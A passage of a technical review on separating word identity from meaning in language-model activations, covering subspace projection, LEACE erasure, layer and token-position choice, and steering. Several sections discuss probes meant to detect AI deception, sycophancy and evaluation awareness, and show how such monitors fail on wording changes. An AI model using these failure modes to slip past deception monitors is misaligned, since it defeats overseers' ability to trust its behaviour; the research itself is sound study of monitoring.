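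In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the middle and 0.29 in the last, which means word form's share fell from 87% to about 65%. The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-13B it fell from 0.91 to 0.26, and in LLaMA-2-70B it averaged 0.45, which means word form's share was about 73%.

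These shares are rough and probably too high. WordNet, the dictionary that supplied the synonyms, often groups words with slightly different meanings, which lowers the measured effect of meaning. Most of the models also process the target word without access to later context that would settle its sense. BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, had lower minimums (0.21 and 0.25) than GPT-2. The paper ignores the interaction because it was below 0.04 in all models, but in LLaMA-2-70B the whole gap between $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ was only 0.041.

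### Features and neurons that blend senses

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features, each ideally representing one concept. They don't solve the problem of separating word identity from meaning. Of the features active for an ambiguous word, 18–33% in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M responded about equally to both of its senses. Using four times as many features in GPT-2 hardly changed this.

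A feature that fails to distinguish a word's senses isn't necessarily a word detector. One GPT-2 feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", although its automatically generated label describes adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes lexical form. But these words have no form in common, and the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may respond to something very general.

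Keeping only the neurons that best distinguish senses is a mild form of removal, and it brought modest gains. On a test of 20 ambiguous nouns, classifiers using these neurons identified the sense 89.8% of the time in GPT-2, compared with 88.3% for classifiers using all neurons. Classifiers using the neurons that supposedly don't distinguish senses still reached 83.6%, so together those neurons contained a lot of information about meaning.

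### Projecting out a word-form subspace

To find a subspace for word form, Ait Hou and Hwa started from the word-minus-synonym differences for 62 words. Principal component analysis then gave the dimensions in which these differences vary most. If the columns of $U$ are the first $k$ of these dimensions, all of length 1 and perpendicular, the cleaned activation is

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

The table shows how this changed the gap $s_{10} - s_{01}$, averaged over layers. The last two columns come from applying the additive formula above to the paper's figures.

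| Model | Dimensions removed | Gap | $R_{\text{lex}}$ | Word form, $F$ | Meaning, $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | unknown | unknown |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 0.097 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1B | 20 | 0.033 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1B | 50 | −0.032 | below 0 | unknown | unknown |

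Removing 20 dimensions shrank the gap by 60–66%. The paper reports a reduction of 37–51%, but those percentages are the fall in the ratio. In both models, word form's contribution fell by almost half while meaning's stayed about the same, which is what a good removal should do. The paper's figures add up only if synonyms became more similar. Its text says they became less similar, which would suggest damage to meaning, but the signs are probably reversed.

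### Deciding when to stop

Ait Hou and Hwa consider the confound eliminated at 50 dimensions because the gap has reversed. But the gap is a poor guide to when to stop, because it compares word form with meaning. It reaches zero when the two contribute equally, which is while word form still has an effect. A reversal shows only that meaning now contributes more than word form.

Fifty dimensions may still be about right. If meaning still contributed 0.03 to 0.04 after the removal, a gap of around −0.03 would put word form's contribution close to zero. But the removal may also have changed meaning's contribution, and the paper doesn't give the similarities needed to check.

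An auditor can measure the two contributions separately by comparing each with unrelated pairs:

$$F = s_{10} - s_{00}, \qquad M = s_{01} - s_{00}$$

The auditor removes dimensions until $F$ is close to zero and stops earlier if $M$ starts to fall. If $M$ falls while $F$ is still large, projection can't separate word form from meaning in these activations, and the auditor needs another method.

These measurements require words that were not used to build the subspace. The 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, and removing all of them would make each word's average activation identical to that of its synonyms. The gap is therefore guaranteed to narrow somewhat for those words, and the paper reports no test on others. The auditor also has to build a new subspace for the residual stream, because the paper's subspace lies inside the MLPs.

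A few coordinates with unusually large values can dominate any subspace found this way. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before separating the effect of individual words from that of grammatical class. At the deepest layer, the two effects overlapped by less than 1%, so projecting out class left more than 99% of the word effect. Word identity can thus be nearly perpendicular to a more abstract property, but a concept like danger may overlap more with its typical words than "noun" does with any particular noun.

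### When the word vector contains the concept

Suppose that danger is $v = (1, 0)$ and "warning" is $u = (1, 2)$, so the word's vector points partly towards danger. Projecting out the word changes the danger vector to

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u = (1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{5}(1, 2) = (0.8, -0.4)$$

The projection reduces its squared length from 1 to 0.8, which is a reasonable loss for removing one word. The coffee machine text, which scored 1 on the balanced direction, now scores 0, and the text about the cut brake lines scores 0.8.

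The loss grows with every further danger word. Suppose that $k$ words each have the same component along danger and a separate component of length 2. Projecting out all of them removes a share of

$$\frac{k}{k + 4}$$

of the danger vector's squared length. This is a half for four words and five sixths for twenty. With the noise from the earlier example, the best possible AUROC for danger among texts without these words falls from 0.92 to 0.90 after removing one word, and to 0.72 after removing twenty. A drop like this could easily look like proof that the readout was only ever detecting vocabulary.

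Subtracting synonyms from each other, as Ait Hou and Hwa did, reduces this risk. If "alert" has the vector $v + 2e$, where $e$ is a component specific to that word, the difference between "warning" and "alert" has no danger component. Projecting out such differences leaves $v$ unchanged, provided that the synonyms express the concept equally strongly. If they don't, the difference keeps part of the concept, as "murder" minus "kill" would keep some criminal intent.

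### Linear erasure and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for removing all linear information about a label. The paper uses labels such as gender, but the label can also be the presence of a word. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out whatever correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling:

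$$r(h) = h - W^{+}PW(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ does the rescaling and $W^{+}$ undoes it, and $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. For a single word, this simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{f \cdot (h - \mu)}{f \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad f = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average activation with the word minus the average without it, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. In the earlier terms, LEACE estimates the word's presence with its filter $f$ and subtracts along its pattern $\delta$. Plain projection uses $\delta$ for both, which *MidSteer* (2026) shows to be the special case in which activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in every coordinate.

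After erasure, texts with and without the word have the same average activation. The paper proves that the averages are equal if and only if no linear classifier can get a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as that of logistic regression. Of all the linear maps with an added constant that meet this condition, LEACE changes the activations least on average. LEACE removed part-of-speech information from BERT by erasing 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method erased 360 and still left some of the information behind. When the researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

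LEACE's guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the data used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to image embeddings of faces. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the guarantee requires. On new faces, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. In an audit, a score of 0.5 on the fitting data therefore confirms only that the formula works.

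LEACE is also better suited to a short list of suspected words than to all word identity. Erasing a label with $k$ classes can remove up to $k - 1$ dimensions, so erasing the identity of every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary might remove all 4,096 dimensions of an activation.

### Erasing a word that goes with the concept

LEACE has the same problem as regression when the word and the concept are correlated. In the original danger data, the difference between texts with and without "warning" is $(0.71, 2)$, so LEACE removes some of the information about danger along with the word. Any linear readout that still detects danger then gives the word a negative weight.

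He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If danger is correlated with the word "warning", no linear readout can detect danger, ignore the word among equally dangerous texts, and also have the same average for texts with and without the word. A readout that met the first two conditions would score texts with "warning" higher on average because more of them are dangerous, but global erasure requires the averages to be equal.

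They demonstrated the effect with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs were easier to detect in images with a tube than in images without one before erasure, but harder afterwards. A classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

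Their alternative erases the tube separately within each diagnosis, which raised the detector's AUROC to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as before (0.767). Applied to a word such as "warning", this method removes the difference the word makes among dangerous texts and the difference it makes among harmless ones. To estimate both, the auditor needs enough texts in all four cells (dangerous and harmless, each with and without the word). When the four cells are equal in size, ordinary LEACE also recovers the word's own vector, so balancing the data solves most of the problem here too.

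### Reading through heads that copy meanings

Another option is to keep only what certain attention heads pass on. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words and others that copy single tokens. They gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and then repeated the sequence. In a second run, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the original run just before "w" was due, and measured whether "ax" became more likely. A head that promotes a token two steps ahead probably carries information about the whole word. To find token-copying heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured whether the next token became more likely.

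Disabling the word-copying heads damaged translation and synonym generation but left verbatim copying intact. Disabling 32 token-copying heads instead made Llama-2-7B paraphrase a sentence that it was supposed to copy. The researchers also moved the outputs of 80 word-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word, and the model produced "child" in Chinese. This is strong evidence that these outputs aren't tied to a particular spelling. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but disabling the token-copying heads had more mixed effects in Pythia-6.9B.

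Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned the heads into a filter for activations. Every head $i$ has a matrix $V_i$ that determines what it reads and a matrix $O_i$ that determines what it writes. Adding up their products over the top 80 word-copying heads gives a "concept lens":

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{80} O_i V_i, \qquad h' = Lh$$

A "token lens" uses the token-copying heads instead. The researchers tested both lenses on analogies in Llama-2-7B, for example whether the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" is closest to "Beijing". The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% on raw activations to 80%. The token lens did better on spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding".

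With 80 heads, the lens uses all 4,096 dimensions, so it strengthens some information and weakens the rest without strictly removing anything. Keeping only its 256 strongest dimensions preserved the accuracy, so an auditor could use that version to actually remove the others. Both lenses failed on many relations. The tests covered one model and single words after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to". The candidates for the nearest word came only from the same task.

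The analogy test was designed for static word vectors, so passing it shows that the lens brings out word meaning, but not that it distinguishes a threat from a text about threats. The lens could even make associated vocabulary more of a problem, because suppressing spelling should make differently spelled words such as "coffin" and "casket" more alike.

An auditor using the lens builds the direction from $Lh$ instead of $h$. The lens is linear, so the new direction is $Lw$, where $w$ is the original difference in means, and a text's score is $(Lh) \cdot (Lw)$. If some words were more frequent in one set of the original texts than in the other, the direction still contains the meanings of those words.

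### Checking what the removal did

Removing anything from a model's activations may lower performance, so the auditor needs a control that removes something irrelevant. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. In the control, erasing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left the error at 0.69.

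A random control is fairer if it matches the amount of variance removed, as Barenholtz's did, and not just the number of dimensions. Twenty random dimensions out of 4,096 contain about 0.5% of the variance on average, whereas twenty word-form dimensions may contain much more. One way to match the variance is to remove random directions drawn from the principal components with the most variance. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the loss from removing the word-form dimensions with the spread of the random results.

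Testing a token-identity probe on new texts shows how much linear word information is left. Even if the probe scores low, words may still influence similarity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found signs of this at layers where token identity is harder to decode.

The crossed set provides the most direct test of whether the removal worked. The auditor rebuilds the direction from the cleaned training activations and measures the concept and word effects on held-out texts. In the example with "warning" at $(1, 2)$ and balanced data, the projection reduces the concept effect from 1 to 0.8 and the word effect from 1 to 0, so the removal worked.

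If both effects disappear, either the readout was detecting only words or the removal also destroyed the concept. Training a new probe for danger on a separate crossed set helps distinguish these cases. If the probe succeeds on the original activations but fails on the cleaned ones, the removal destroyed the concept. If it succeeds on both, the concept is still there and the original direction did not capture it.

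## Choosing the layer and the token position

The checks so far test a readout at a single layer and token position chosen beforehand. The choice matters because the same extraction method gives a different direction at every layer, and those directions can contain different amounts of word identity. Most researchers either take the layer with the best validation score or fix a layer near the middle of the model in advance, and neither approach favours meaning over word identity.

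### Taking the layer with the best score

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built detectors for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each of the 32 layers, they measured the AUROC of a difference in means using five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13, so they used layer 12.

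The layer was selected without using the final test sets, but the validation score was still a good guide only to performance on texts built like the training data. On new texts of that kind, where identical answers follow an honest or a deceptive scenario, four of the five deception detectors scored above 0.95. On texts where the answers themselves differ, the best detector scored 0.706.

A validation score can also favour a layer where only wording can be detected. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to several existing lie detectors in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The rule selected layer 4 for one detector and layer 5 for another. The layer-4 detector was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. A few layers of attention can carry forward the one word that differs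 between the instructions, which is probably enough to separate the two sets. On five tests with other kinds of text, this detector's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.65.

The researchers therefore also tried the detector at a deeper layer, layer 22, which they chose using a set of role-played lies. Its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.86 on answers from models playing characters with false beliefs. But it fell from 0.52 to 0.17 on a test where the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it, so at layer 22 the detector usually rated the false answer as more truthful.

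When several layers tie, choosing the earliest makes a lexical readout more likely, because word information is available first. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On an easy data set, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer. On a harder one, the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. According to the paper, this is because the evidence of bias in these texts is particular words, which are easiest to read in early layers.

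### Keeping the choice apart from the test

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of brain-wave recordings to measure how much choosing the layer by its test score raises the result. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

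The effect is much smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which divides its test words into three groups, tests each group at the layer that did best on the other two, and averages the three results. Taking the best layer on all the words would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. The paper tests twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, from the embedding layer to the last. Its preliminary runs had tested every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from and could have made them look better for that reason alone.

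Trying three token positions at each of 32 layers raises the earlier estimate of this inflation from 0.04 to about 0.05, because there are more candidates to choose from. Selecting on separate data removes the inflation, but it doesn't correct for word identity if the selection texts have the same lexical confound as the training texts.

### Where word identity is hardest to decode

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues measured the influence of wording and meaning at every layer. They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to compare the meanings of texts.

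Their main test uses the triplets of anchor, paraphrase and distractor described earlier. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". A harder distractor changes "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" to "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The researchers scaled each text's activation to length 1 and calculated the share of triplets on which each layer succeeded. Random distances would give a success rate of one third.

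With averaged activations, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while with the last token it stalled or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, but failures remained common on the harder data set, SugarCrepe++. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second.

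To find out how much word identity each layer contains, the researchers also trained a probe to identify the token at each position. The probe applies a linear map and a constant shift to the activation, then picks the most similar vector in the model's input embedding table. Its accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, then fell again near the end.

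The middle layers may not be the best place to look for meaning, because they also had the most failures on the triplet test. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence-similarity tasks dipped there too, at roughly 40–60% of the model's depth, while reranking scores were almost constant and clustering scores were noisy. Probes for word senses in Gemma 3 12B showed a similar dip, and the later layers did no better than the early ones. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that in the middle layers the models have suppressed the wording but not yet fully organised the meaning.

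Wording can still strongly influence similarity when tokens are hard to decode. A token-identity probe tests whether the exact token at one position can be recovered, while an average over a sentence combines weak traces from every position. Two sentences that share nine words out of ten can therefore have similar averages even if no single word is easy to decode. This makes a poor probe score weak evidence that a readout at that layer doesn't depend on wording.

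The paper also tested BERTScore, which compares two texts through their activations at one layer of a separate language model. Its developers had chosen that layer so that the scores would agree with human judgement. For each of 500 documents, the researchers had a model write a text that reused the document's words to talk about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary 64% of the time. Choosing the layer by agreement with human ratings on ordinary texts had not made the metric favour meaning over wording when the two conflicted.

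### The case for intermediate layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Layer by Layer* that intermediate layers often contain better representations than the last one. They used the activations from each layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, for 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gains were 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

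Skean and colleagues attribute this to compression. They measured the entropy of each prompt's activations, which is low when the activations vary along only a few directions. In Pythia, entropy fell in the middle layers and rose again later. They interpret the low point as a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise, and the last layer as too specialised in predicting the next token. Among the image models they tested, only the one trained to predict the next patch of a picture had a similar dip. Accuracy in the others rose towards the last layer, which supports the link with next-step prediction.

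In both papers, the last layer is not reliably the best. Their results differ for the middle layers. In Rizwan and colleagues' models, scores for meaning were weak at the point of greatest compression and usually highest in the last few layers. In one of those models, the scores dipped while entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression can't fully explain the dip.

Differences in models and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues' comparison also slightly favours intermediate layers, because it compares the best of many layers with the last layer alone. Averaging over 32 tasks should keep that advantage small, so it is unlikely to explain gains as large as 16%.

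Neither paper answers the main question for an auditor. Texts in the same category tend to share vocabulary, so a layer can do well on many of these tasks by representing words rather than meaning. The triplet test controls for shared vocabulary, but like RSA it compares whole activations, so a layer that does poorly on it may still have a good direction for one concept.

### What a score at the first layer means

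By an older rule of thumb, a concept found at the first or last layer is probably just a token. Fabien applied this rule to gender directions in the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B, in a post for the auditing organisation SaferAI. The method takes two sentences, such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is", and swaps the parts of their activations that lie along a candidate direction. If the swap works at the output of the first or last layer, Fabien suspects that it only exchanges tokens.

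Fabien's results give the rule some support. The difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he" worked on simple tests at the last layer but failed in the middle of the model. A direction found there using only English sentences also worked on French ones.

The rule is useful as a warning, but a concept direction found in the middle layers can still reflect word identity. Rizwan and colleagues found that wording had the most influence in those layers, and the format detector in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* made much the same errors from layer 8 to layer 31. Success at the first layer also means different things at different token positions.

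If every text ends with the same token, layer 0 should give an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at the last token. In models that add a position vector to the input, the texts must also have the same length. A higher AUROC means the data has a flaw, such as harmless texts ending in question marks more often than dangerous ones. The auditor should correct the flaw before interpreting any later layer.

A single attention layer can bring a weighted average of all the earlier words to the last position, so the readout at layer 1 may amount to a weighted word count. A jump in AUROC from 0.5 at layer 0 to 0.8 at layer 1 is therefore not evidence that the model represents meaning by layer 1.

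When the auditor averages over tokens, layer 0 is a word-only baseline built from the model's input embeddings. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-8B, this baseline reached 87% accuracy for ambition, so words alone were enough to classify most of their texts.

Papers also number layers differently, so "layer 0" can mean either the embeddings or the output of the first layer that processes them. An auditor should label the embedding layer explicitly, because results from the two have very different implications.

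### Late layers and the next word

A late layer may reflect a word that isn't in the text yet. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how two 32-billion-parameter models arrive at their next token. In the last phase, a few strong updates write the token into the activation. Until then, comparing activations with the model's own output vectors reveals almost nothing about that token. But a more flexible method ranked it first among about 100,000 vocabulary tokens about 20% of the time as early as layer 1. The next token can therefore affect a readout at almost any depth, though the risk is greatest at the end.

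Suppose a model usually begins its reply to dangerous requests with "Sorry" and its reply to harmless ones with "Sure". A readout from a late layer at the end of the request could separate the two kinds of request almost perfectly by detecting which word the model is about to write. A baseline that uses only the words of the request wouldn't reveal this. The auditor can instead give a classifier the model's next-token probabilities and measure how much the readout adds to them, as in conditional probing.

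Another solution is to take the reading at a position where the next token is the same in every text. Von Klinski and colleagues' own lie detector uses the marker that ends the assistant's turn. This marker is identical in every sample and has little meaning of its own, and the chat template largely determines what follows it. Attention can still carry information about the reply's words to that position, so this choice removes cues from the current and next tokens but not from the reply's vocabulary.

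### Last token or average

The best position for detection depends on where the texts differ. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes conversations, the evidence may be anywhere in the conversation. Detectors that used every token had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on real conversations, compared with 0.69 for those that used only the last token. For sycophancy, last-token detectors did better, and the best reached 0.88.

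The sycophancy replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", where only the last word or so distinguishes agreement from correction, so averaging dilutes the difference. But the best-scoring position is also close to that word, so its advantage may be partly lexical. A detector could succeed by responding to the repetition of the user's answer. The training data includes honest agreements, which also repeat the user's answer, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure how well the detectors separate them from sycophantic ones.

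*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared the last token with the average over tokens for difference-in-means directions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In early layers, both had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, at around 0.8. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages did better than the last token on the triplets with changed names, but often no better on SugarCrepe++. These results don't conflict, because the first study measured how well a direction separates two classes, while Rizwan and colleagues measured how whole activations compare when wording and meaning disagree. Together, the results suggest that a higher AUROC at the last token doesn't guarantee less lexical influence.

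Rizwan and colleagues also repeated the triplet test with different instructions before the texts. The curves across layers hardly changed for averages (distance correlation 0.993) but changed more for the last token (0.78). An auditor who uses the last token should therefore keep the surrounding prompt constant and repeat the test with at least one other prompt.

A direction built at one position may work poorly at another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker built directions at the last token, then scored every token and kept the highest score. This lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 compared with scoring only the last token. Averaging the activations and rebuilding the direction from the averages lowered the AUROC by at most 0.016 for truthfulness. For sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, it gave a small gain that was not statistically significant.

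Changing the position can reverse a readout. In Nemotron3-49B, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the AUROC at the last token was above 0.7 only in the earliest layers and near 0.5 later. Averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards, which means the direction ranked the classes in the wrong order. The researchers had set the direction's sign on two benchmarks, and it reversed on a third. The auditor should fix the sign before the test, because flipping it afterwards would make this failure look like a success.

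### Why a flat curve can't locate meaning

Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 0.44 of each model's depth. They later checked the choice by testing ten depths in three models. The table gives the AUROC of the best direction for truthfulness at six of those depths.

| Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 1/4 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
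| 3/8 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 1/2 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 3/4 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 7/8 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth upwards, for each model and concept. The same was true of sentiment and of whether the model could answer a question correctly. When the researchers chose the best direction on one half of the held-out data and tested it on the other, the layer they had fixed was always within 0.006 of the best one. Fixing a layer in advance therefore made detection almost no worse, and it avoided selection bias.

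But we can't tell from a curve this flat which layer the model works out the meaning in. The residual stream carries information forward, so whatever is readable at layer 12 may still be readable at layer 28. The readout may also detect different things at different layers without any visible change in AUROC. In the danger example with noise, the directions $(1, 1.4)$ and $(1, 0)$ had almost the same AUROC. If the first came from layer 12 and the second from layer 20, the curve would look flat, even though the word would dominate the score at layer 12 and contribute nothing at layer 20. The sweep also starts at one eighth of the depth, so it has no layer 0 result to show what AUROC the words alone would give.

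Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations, and suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. Since deception was almost perfectly readable up to layer 20, an auditor could use layer 19 or 20 for all three with little loss on the training data. The layer at which each behaviour's readability levels off would be better evidence for their suggestion than the layer at which it peaks. The best layer for steering may differ from the best layer for reading.

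### Selecting on a crossed set

A better procedure needs three separate sets of texts. The auditor uses the first set to build a direction for every candidate layer and token position, chooses among these directions on the second, and reports the chosen direction's result on the third. The second and third should both be crossed sets, and the third should include sources or cue words that don't appear in the other two.

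For each candidate, the auditor calculates one AUROC on the cells where the word and the concept agree and another on the conflict cells, then chooses the candidate whose lower AUROC is highest. Using the conflict cells alone would favor a readout that counts the word as evidence against danger, like the one that regression produced in the previous section.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can change the choice. Each readout is the sum of a concept effect for danger, a word effect for "warning", and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary test has the same word frequencies as the original danger data.

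| Layer | Concept effect | Word effect | Ordinary AUROC | Agreeing cells | Conflict cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 28 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Layer 12 is the best choice by ordinary AUROC, but the readout there ranks most of the conflicting pairs in the wrong order. On the crossed set, layer 20 is better, because the lower AUROC is 0.86 there and 0.36 at layer 12. The ordinary AUROC doesn't show this difference, since it varies by only 0.03 from layer 12 upwards.

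The selection set must be large enough to detect such differences. With 50 texts in each conflict cell, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.04, and with 200, about 0.02. If several layers' scores are too close to distinguish, the auditor should report the tie and break it by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the middle of the tied range. Taking the earliest layer would favour the layers closest to the input words.

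The auditor should publish all three AUROCs at every layer from 0 up, for each position tried. Readers can then see whether the chosen layer is part of a broad region of high scores or an isolated peak that may be due to chance, and how much of the ordinary score was already available from the embeddings.

It also helps to include a second curve from an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. In the study of brain-wave models, the largest advantage of an intermediate layer that survived proper selection was 0.202, but the untrained copy had a similar curve, so the advantage came from the architecture rather than training. An untrained language model still gives each token its own random vector, so a direction read from it can detect words that appeared in the direction's training texts, but the model has no learned similarity between words such as "coffin" and "casket". With averaged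 readouts, the gap between the two curves at layer 0 gives a rough estimate of how much those learned similarities add.

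## What steering can and cannot show about meaning

A readout chosen on a crossed set still relies on a correlation between activations and labels. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model writes, and many researchers take the result as proof of what the direction means. They argue that if adding a danger direction makes the model write as though there were danger, the model must use that direction to represent danger, so a high score along it means that danger is present.

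Scherbakov and colleagues added their story-based directions to the middle layers of three models answering neutral prompts. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant and reading fluently. The combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at each model's best setting. From this and successful detection, they concluded that the directions capture their intended concepts.

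Steering provides evidence that detection alone does not, because researchers change the activations and observe the effect. This is relevant to Yetman's condition that a representation play a causal part in behaviour. But a direction can change behaviour just by making certain words more likely, and even one that detects a concept perfectly can have no effect when used for steering.

### Promoting words directly

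A model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with an output vector $u_z$ for every token $z$ in the vocabulary. Leaving out rescaling, adding $\alpha w$ to that activation changes each token's probability to

$$p'(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\alpha\, u_z \cdot w}$$

If $\alpha\, u_z \cdot w$ is 2 for the word "danger" and 0 for all other words, the probability of "danger" rises from 1% to about 7%. This can happen without any part of the model processing the meaning of danger.

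Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered with a direction made from two tokens. When Gemma 2 2B produced JSON, a structured data format, it always wrapped it in code-fence markers. The researchers subtracted the marker's output vector from that of an opening brace and added the result at layers 20 to 25. The markers disappeared from every answer, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant tokens had this effect. So a direction can pass both controls and still be only a preference for one token over another.

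Steering that promotes a word can also look like better reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", even when asked whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies that Alice is married to Alice. Adding a difference in means between successes and failures at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%. The same direction lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on items the model already handled well, because the model now called most of them contradictions.

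Adding a constant to the score of the label word gave the same accuracy as steering, on the contradictions and on three other reasoning tests. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, and steering only at the label produced the full improvement, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. This is strong evidence that the direction changed the label word and not the reasoning.

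The paper's results for weaker steering are inconsistent. According to the text, no strength repaired the contradictions without damaging the other items, but the table lists perfect accuracy on the mixed data at several lower strengths. A constant push towards one label could produce even perfect accuracy if the model already leaned slightly more towards "contradiction" on the true contradictions than on the other items.

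Asking unrelated questions can reveal such a bias. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into their activations. A vector that made "yes" more likely in general would make a model seem to notice the concept. The researchers therefore injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The injections did not make "yes" more common.

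### Where steering works

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the output vectors to predict when steering works. The method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation as if it were the last one. Billa recorded how often this gave the right answer at each layer, then steered with a difference in means and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. The tests covered up to 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models. The best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

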